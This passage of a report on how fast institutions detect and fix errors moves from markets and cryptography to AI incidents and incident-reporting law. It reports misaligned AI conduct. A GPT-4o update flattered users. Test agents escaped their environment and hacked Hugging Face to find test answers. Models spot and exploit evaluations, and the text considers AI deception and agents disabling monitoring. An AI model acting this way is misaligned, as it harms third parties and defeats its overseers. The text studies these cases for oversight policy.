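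The new trading pauses did little to protect the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server started sending orders by mistake. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million unintended trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. The pauses responded to sharp price moves, but most of the 154 stocks didn't move enough. Knight had no automatic limit to stop its orders when its total holdings grew too large.

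The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed them as alerts. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers send bad orders too. A hurried correction can make an error worse, so it is safer to stop the system before trying to repair it.

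### Quick assessment and slow replacement in cryptography

Cryptographers expect researchers to attack their systems, and they trust the systems that survive. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to resist quantum computers. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately shared results on it, including a new attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

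The panel could answer quickly because it had two weeks' notice and only had to decide whether the attack would make the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, easier to break. It found that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest versions, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. The panel expects the attack to improve, so it advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems that allow quick replacement. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

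This quick verdict was that nothing needed replacing immediately. Replacing older systems such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break, takes years. NIST opened its search for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 to finish, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026).

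NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) explains that cryptographic algorithms are built into applications, hardware and communication protocols. Two computers can communicate only if both support the same method, so neither owner can switch off the old method until the other supports the new one. NIST also has to test products that use the new methods, and one of its officials told CyberScoop that recent staff losses had worsened the backlog.

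The wait became more dangerous in December 2026. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up the switch to new cryptographic standards, after AI companies disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new standards were unaffected. Both companies will finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, so at least part of the usual delay comes from giving the work low priority.

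The warning was hard to act on because nobody officially named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. If he is right, the detection time was about 26 years for one of these curves, which the US government standardized in 2000. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate the decision time. Secrecy makes an attack harder to copy, but it also means users don't know what to replace first.

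Even a perfect replacement can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored to decrypt later. Early testing is far more useful against that kind of harm. In July 2026, researchers used AI to attack HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still considering, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Anthropic's model recovered working keys for a small test version within hours. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

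### What fast correction depends on

The times vary widely, even within one field:

| Case | Time to a stop or an assessment | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | 20 months |
| A320 update | 29 days after the incident | A few days for most aircraft |
| Security flaws | Often up to 90 days for the maker to issue a patch | Median of 43 days for organisations to install it |
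| Flash crash | About 13 minutes after the large sale began | Worst trades cancelled after the close |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Most trades stood |
| Lattice results | 14 days after private disclosure | No replacement needed |

Most of the quickest responses only stopped the harm at first, and the repair or explanation came later. Journals can do something similar by issuing an expression of concern, but they did so for only 75 of the 891 papers in the women's health complaints.

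Institutions also correct errors faster when the errors are hard to overlook. A crash leaves wreckage and a trading loss appears in the accounts, but a false paper can look exactly like a sound one. Visible errors can still go uncorrected, though. Journals have corrected or retracted only 55% of the papers in which Elisabeth Bik found duplicated images.

People who report errors need protection. Aviation protects pilots who do so by waiving penalties, but critics of scientific papers have much less protection. In 2023 the Harvard professor Francesca Gino sued three researchers who had publicly questioned her data, asking for at least $25 million. A judge dismissed the claims against them in 2024, but the prospect of such a lawsuit could still discourage other critics.

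Journals also lack a separate investigator. Editors judge papers that their own journal accepted, and universities and hospitals investigate their own staff, as Andrew Wakefield's employer did. Aviation has the same weakness where Boeing staff check Boeing's work. Even the cryptography panel, which had no stake in the attack, relied on Anthropic for early access to the attack.

Editors can retract a flawed paper without anyone's permission, but they often wait for more proof, as the FAA did after the first crash. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. An overseer should therefore ask how often officials have used the power and how much evidence they required first.

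Reaching every user is probably the hardest condition for journals to meet, because a journal doesn't know who has read a paper, whereas an airline knows which of its aircraft need a repair. On Wikipedia, volunteers had left unchanged a third of the citations that needed correcting.

These conditions may not explain all of the difference. Knight lost its own money, and an airline that crashes an aircraft loses passengers and customers, whereas a journal usually loses little by leaving a bad paper online. Organisations that suffer from their own errors have more reason to build good reporting systems, so those losses may be part of why the systems exist. Four fields chosen for their fast responses can't separate the two explanations.

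### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI failures are often less visible than plane crashes. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that they tend to appear as fluent text that hides a mistake, and a user who believes the text has no reason to report it. A reporting system modelled on aviation's would mostly collect the failures that users can recognise.

Outsiders also have less authority over AI than over aircraft. The FAA can ground an aircraft against its maker's wishes, while independent evaluators of AI can examine a model and warn about it but can't stop its release. If a developer runs a model itself, it can go back to an earlier version, much as airlines reversed the A320 update, but this helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

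The aviation industry learns from long experience with similar machines. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a lesson from one accident can protect passengers for years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and one model's safety record may be weak evidence of how safe the next one is.

The comparison with markets holds only when there is something simple to measure. An exchange can halt trading at a 7% fall because everyone sees the same index, but no single number measures how much harm a chatbot's advice is doing. Automatic limits are more practical for AI agents, because software can count how much they spend, how many messages they send and how often they access outside computers. Knight's losses show why the choice of limit matters. The exchange was watching prices while the firm's holdings grew out of control.

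## How quickly AI developers and regulators find and fix errors now

A company that runs its own AI model can replace it for every user in a day or two. Most of the delay in fixing a fault comes earlier, before staff have noticed it and decided that it matters. Incident-reporting laws do little to shorten this delay, because their deadlines begin only when a developer discovers an incident.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

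On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI staff ran it through sets of test questions, on which it generally did well, and gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model before release said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update.

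The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it suspects this favoured agreeable answers. Its user trials also count thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in them.

OpenAI staff monitored how people used the new version over the weekend after its release. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives were raising concerns about it, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version. According to The Decoder (2025), free users had the earlier version by Tuesday, and paying users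 were due to get it later that day.

Detection took at most three days from the start of the release. OpenAI made the first correction within hours, and the earlier version reached everyone about two days later. But if the testers' unease counts as a credible report, OpenAI was warned before the release, and the whole delay counts as decision time.

OpenAI could act quickly because users noticed the fault and complained in public, and because the earlier version was ready to use. OpenAI couldn't be sure how sycophantic that version was, since no release test had measured sycophancy. The rollback also did nothing for people who had already acted on the model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting anyone who had received bad advice.

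The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first account as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. In this fuller account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good.

### How OpenAI traced an intrusion to its own models

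In July 2026 OpenAI took longer to discover what its models had done. It was testing how well AI agents could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July and had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took between two and five days. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not who was running them. The day after the disclosure, according to a later OpenAI technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

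On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in the company's own network. Staff saw no link with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the intrusion, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

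Agents that played no part in the intrusion triggered the alert. If they had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 24 April 2025 | 11 July 2026 |
| Developer recognises its model's role | 27 April | 20 July |
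| First correction by the developer | 27 April | 20 July |
| Faulty model out of use | 29 April | 29 July |
| Total | 5 days | 18 days |

Eighteen days would be extremely fast for a journal, but the count could start earlier. Agents were already acting against OpenAI's own network on 9 July, and OpenAI's technical report traces the first signs of trouble to May, at least seven weeks before the alert. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a first foothold to high-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. Even Hugging Face, which took a few days to detect them, was too slow to prevent most of the harm.

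OpenAI had full control of the models but needed more than a week to take them all out of use. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had found after the others.

Investigating one incident also uncovered others. A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. Similarly, one discovery about Joachim Boldt led investigators to go back through his earlier papers. A developer that investigates thoroughly will therefore report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its models behave no worse.

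The companies' accounts of the incident needed correcting too. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, so outsiders couldn't calculate how long detection took. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July also corrected its account of other organisations' role. Three days is a very short time for correcting a published report, and it probably helped that many security researchers were reading this one closely.

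The intrusion happened during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of check that overseers ask for in advance. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed it.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

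The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, reports that the European Commission is due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

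| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred or has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | When the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware of the incident |

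All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review reported that an amendment to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties apply to particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and are separate from those the Code of Practice covers.

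Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web.

None of these reporting deadlines limits how long a developer can take to discover an incident. If a developer discovered an incident 300 days after it happened, California would require a report by day 315, and New York and Illinois would require one by day 303. The New York and Illinois deadline is 80% shorter than California's, but in this case it would reduce the total time from incident to report by less than 4%.

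The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead describes it as running from the incident itself, which would have been much stricter. The difference matters most for incidents that take longest to discover. If the deadline ran from the incident, a developer would be in breach after 15 days even if it knew nothing. That would give developers a strong reason to look for problems, but it would also punish them for some faults that nobody could have found in time.

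These deadlines also would not have made OpenAI's announcement in July any quicker. OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion on 21 July. If the intrusion had been reportable everywhere and the reporting periods had started on 20 July, the first reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. Nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

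If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer can benefit from monitoring its models less, because it will discover fewer incidents. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is complete to report. But it can still benefit from monitoring too little to form that belief. Aviation regulators encourage pilots to report by waiving some penalties, but under SB 53 a large developer's main incentive to report is a fine of up to $1 million if it fails to.

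Other parts of these laws may reduce the time it takes to detect errors. California and Illinois must let the public report incidents. SB 53 also protects staff who report dangers and requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois will require yearly outside audits, but only from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

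The reporting rules also set no deadline for a repair. Under the EU code, a developer must describe the cause and its corrective measures, send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The regulator can therefore see that a repair is slow, but the code doesn't forbid the delay. California requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical incidents and fines them if they break their own rules. A developer that promised to repair a certain fault within a week would have to keep that promise, but developers have little reason to make one.

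### Incidents below the threshold

California's government decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law covers four kinds of critical incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury
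- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs a company a few million dollars would usually fall below that threshold, even if no human directed it. The flattering GPT-4o update would also have fallen well below it.

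The faster deadlines that start in January won't close this gap. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the two states' definitions of a critical incident as identical. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber passed, defines the term with nearly the same four categories. A similar intrusion in 2027 could therefore go unreported in all three states. The EU code might cover such an intrusion because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

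Regulators, like developers, need time to correct their errors. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to expand SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations came on 18 November, 120 days after OpenAI's announcement.

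The recommendations would make more incidents reportable, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The announcement gives no dates for those incidents, so readers cannot calculate from it how long developers took to notice them. The recommendations are not yet law, so the four months so far cover only detecting the problem with the rules and part of deciding how to fix it.

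### Gaps in the incident records

Official records can't yet show how quickly developers find their errors. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state must produce anonymous summaries that combine information across cases. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) indicates that New York's first summary will follow a year later, while Illinois has until January 2029. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and her co-authors on how to implement SB 53, California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

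Even the confidential reports may lack the most useful dates, which are when the developer discovered the incident and when it repaired the fault. California law requires the reporting form to cover when the incident happened, why it qualifies, what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally, but not either of those dates.

A regulator could estimate the detection time from the date of the report. If a developer reported a 1 March incident on 1 June, 92 days later, and met California's 15-day deadline, it must have discovered the incident 77 to 92 days after it happened. A 72-hour deadline would narrow the range to 89 to 92 days. Shorter deadlines therefore make detection time easier to measure, even though they do little to reduce it. Adding the dates of discovery and repair to the form would make estimates unnecessary.

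Public databases have a different gap. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database collect cases mainly from news reports, so they miss most failures that journalists never hear about. The database is unlikely to include a false answer in a private conversation or an AI system's escape from a test environment that the developer doesn't disclose.

The database also receives many cases late. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used it to count 123 incidents for 2023. The next edition counted 233 incidents for 2024 and reported a 56.4% rise, which implies about 149 for 2023. If the counting method stayed the same, contributors added about 26 incidents from 2023 after the first count, which had therefore missed about 17% of the later total. This is another case of right truncation, so comparing the newest year with older ones will understate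 any increase. However, some of the recorded increase could come from journalists paying more attention to AI.

### Errors in benchmarks and research on AI

Overseers also rely on published evidence about AI, and some of that evidence contains errors. Many judge a model partly by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. One of the most widely used, MMLU, came out in September 2020 with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions had an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or a question too unclear to answer. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

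Users had spotted individual mistakes earlier, but nearly four years passed before this estimate of how common they were. An error rate of 6.5% hardly matters when models score 40%, but the faulty questions could account for the whole difference between two models that score 90% and 92%. Gema and colleagues published a corrected set of questions, but not all developers switched to it. Ten months later, in April 2025, OpenAI still gave an MMLU score for its GPT-4.1 model.

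SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems released in October 2023, has needed correcting twice. In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to publish SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that software developers had screened for unclear instructions and unfair tests. OpenAI stopped using that version in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found faults in at least 59% of them. It also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training.

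The 82 faulty problems make up only 16% of the 500, but they can account for a larger share of failures as models improve. A model that solves 80% of the problems fails 100 of them, and faulty problems could cause up to 82 of those failures. When models solved only a small fraction of the problems, people had little reason to suspect the questions. The time it takes to detect a faulty benchmark may therefore depend partly on how quickly models improve enough to expose the faults.

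Research on the effects of AI can also mislead overseers. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI. Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it. The Wall Street Journal reported that a computer scientist raised doubts with two of those economists in January 2025, and that the two took the concerns to MIT. On 16 May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked arXiv and the journal considering the paper to withdraw it.

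Detection therefore took about two months and the decision about four, which is quick compared with most disputed journal papers. MIT's announcement cited student privacy and didn't explain what was wrong with the data. The paper had never appeared in a journal, so no journal could retract it. A notice on arXiv reaches only people who look up the paper there, so someone who finds the 44% figure in an article from 2024 may see no warning.

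## Deciding which AI errors can wait for later correction

Overseers who wait for an AI system's errors to appear may find that people already depend on the system, but preventing errors in advance requires guessing which ones will matter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He couldn't eliminate it, but his work suggests which features of an error to examine before release.

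### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but so many other technologies depend on cars that changing them means changing much else. Collingridge called this entrenchment. A company can replace a chatbot in days, but a tax office that has built all its procedures around one can't give it up that quickly.

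Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. In such decisions, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply", and the damage is small and also quick and cheap to repair. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the signs he gave of a technology that is hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power was one of his cases.

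Croy objects that this advice relies on the prediction it was supposed to replace. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted. Croy concludes that developers should keep some easily corrected options open without requiring that all options be easy to correct. He also points out that few technologies are completely unpredictable. Forecasters knew far more about the likely effects of electric cars in 1990 than anyone had known about cars in 1908.

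The objection is sound, but it affects some predictions more than others. An overseer can often tell whether the developer will be able to withdraw an AI system, even without knowing what will go wrong with it.

### The case for trial and error

Collingridge took his view of error from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that no amount of evidence can prove a theory true, so knowledge grows when people find and remove mistakes. Popper applied the same idea to politics, favouring small reforms because people can compare the results with what they expected. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused the trouble. On this view, putting an AI system into limited use can teach overseers things they could never have worked out beforehand.

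The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that taking risks often makes life safer. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, and they usually don't know all of that. Resilience takes less foresight, but it needs money, knowledge and organisations that people can redirect to unexpected problems.

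In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new AI model has little effect until companies build products with it and organisations rearrange their work, which took decades with earlier technologies. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If this pattern holds, institutions will have years to find errors before people trust AI with the most important decisions.

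Those figures are more than two years old. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that people had adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that comparison because a computer cost far more than a chatbot and many people used AI only occasionally. Their objection is a good one about how fast AI changes the economy, but it is less reassuring about errors, because a false answer can reach millions of occasional users on the day a company updates its model.

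### The case for checking first

In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the journey and exploded when the engine restarted. No sensor had detected the problem, and nobody could go and repair the probe.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the story of a NASA probe to explain errors that allow no second attempt. NASA had flown many probes before, but it built each one for a new mission, so each could fail in a new way.

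Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the idea to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* summarises their starting point, that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI's actions serve human interests. Developers can correct today's systems when they misbehave, but a system far more capable than people could stop them from correcting it, or kill them, so there would be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such a system with anything like current methods.

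A correction can also destroy the means of making further corrections. In 1982 NASA engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars and accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. They never regained contact. An AI agent that disabled its own monitoring would leave its developer in a similar position.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, but it describes companies acting on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several companies' tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.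 The companies therefore added safeguards before release rather than wait for conclusive evidence, which might have come only from an attack.

According to the same report, models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous model may pass.

### Where the two sides disagree

Each side's position is more moderate than the one its critics sometimes attack. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Yudkowsky accepts that developers learn from experiments on weaker systems but doubts they'll learn enough.

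Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI would have to prove itself in small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI spreads slowly and that speculative risks should get low priority.

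The paperclip example works only if the AI reveals its faults early. An AI that understood its situation might behave well until it had enough power to ignore its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings. In a reply quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, the AI researcher Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. Another participant says the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to much stronger ones.

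The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 fits both accounts. OpenAI learned about a dangerous kind of behaviour while people could still stop the agents involved. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable systems.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three open questions on which their case depends: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI could overpower people, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Research may narrow the first question, but the second may stay open until an answer would come too late to be useful.

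In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), a discussion of whether AI is a normal technology, the journalist Derek Thompson argued that its risks could justify stopping companies from selling some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection from deliberate misuse, because attackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can do harm. Their case against restrictions therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Automated tools for finding software flaws eventually strengthened defence, although attackers had the advantage for a time and some 15-year-olds brought down major websites.

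Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up. They would use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They don't rule out precaution, but they want stronger reasons for it when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm, when a less restrictive measure would work, or when the burden falls on people who didn't cause the harm.

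### Five questions to ask before release

These disagreements matter less for most individual releases than for AI as a whole. For a particular error, an overseer can ask:

1. Will anyone see it? After OpenAI disclosed its intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Errors like these can stay hidden until somebody searches for them.
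2. Can anyone undo the harm? A company can refund a customer, but it can't make a leaked secret private again.
3. How much harm will build up before the fix, given how many people use the system and how much damage each use does?
4. Does someone have both the power and a reason to stop it? An outside evaluator may have the reason without the power, and a developer with the power may lose sales by using it.
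5. Will the fix reach every copy? It can if the developer runs the system on its own computers, but not if people have downloaded it.

An AI system needs a prior check if it could cause severe harm that nobody can undo, or if it is dangerous and the developer can't recall it. Later correction is usually enough if people will notice the error and somebody can and will reverse it. For cases in between, the developer can stage the release by giving the system to a small group, watching what happens and expanding access only if nothing serious goes wrong.

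The first stage has to be large enough to expose the fault. If a fault appears in a fraction $r$ of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

A trial of 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of exposing a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 uses. Somebody also has to recognise the fault when it happens, which is why OpenAI's small trial of its flattering GPT-4o model failed. No trial of this kind would expose a system that behaved well only while people were watching it.

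Staged release can also give others time to prepare. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use a powerful model to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because freely available models are only months behind.

### What a prior check costs

Checking a system before it is used delays its benefits along with its harms. Wildavsky and Wildavsky criticise a version of the precautionary principle that San Francisco adopted in 2003, under which the city should not postpone protective measures merely because the science was uncertain. They argue that it assumes the measures do no harm. A rule that keeps a useful medical tool out of hospitals for a year may cause deaths, though nobody can identify the patients the tool would have saved.

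Checkers also reject safe models. If ten of every 1,000 models are dangerous, a check that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones will block eight dangerous models and 99 safe ones. Officials have little reason to block fewer safe models if people blame them only for the failures they let through. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar problem in medicine, where a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

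A wrong approval can be worse than no check, because people trust it. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s one leading authority's findings came to determine the safe limit for lead exposure, and the limit was wrong. Because a single expert dominated, there was little chance that anyone would catch the mistake.

The timing of a check also matters. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses a software component and builds the rest of a program on it. A reviewer who interrupts too early may not know enough to judge the choice, but one who waits until the end may have to ask for much of the work to be redone.

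Restrictions, like technologies, can become entrenched. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case as a warning about restricting AI. It is a reason to give new restrictions an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping them, though it doesn't show that every restriction is a mistake.

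A prior check is worthwhile compared with later correction if

$$p \times d \times H > K$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the system has the error, $H$ is the harm the error would do before anyone corrected it, $d$ is the share of such errors that the check catches, and $K$ is the cost of the check, including delay and wrongly rejected systems. The three examples below use this comparison with invented numbers.

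### A wrong legal deadline
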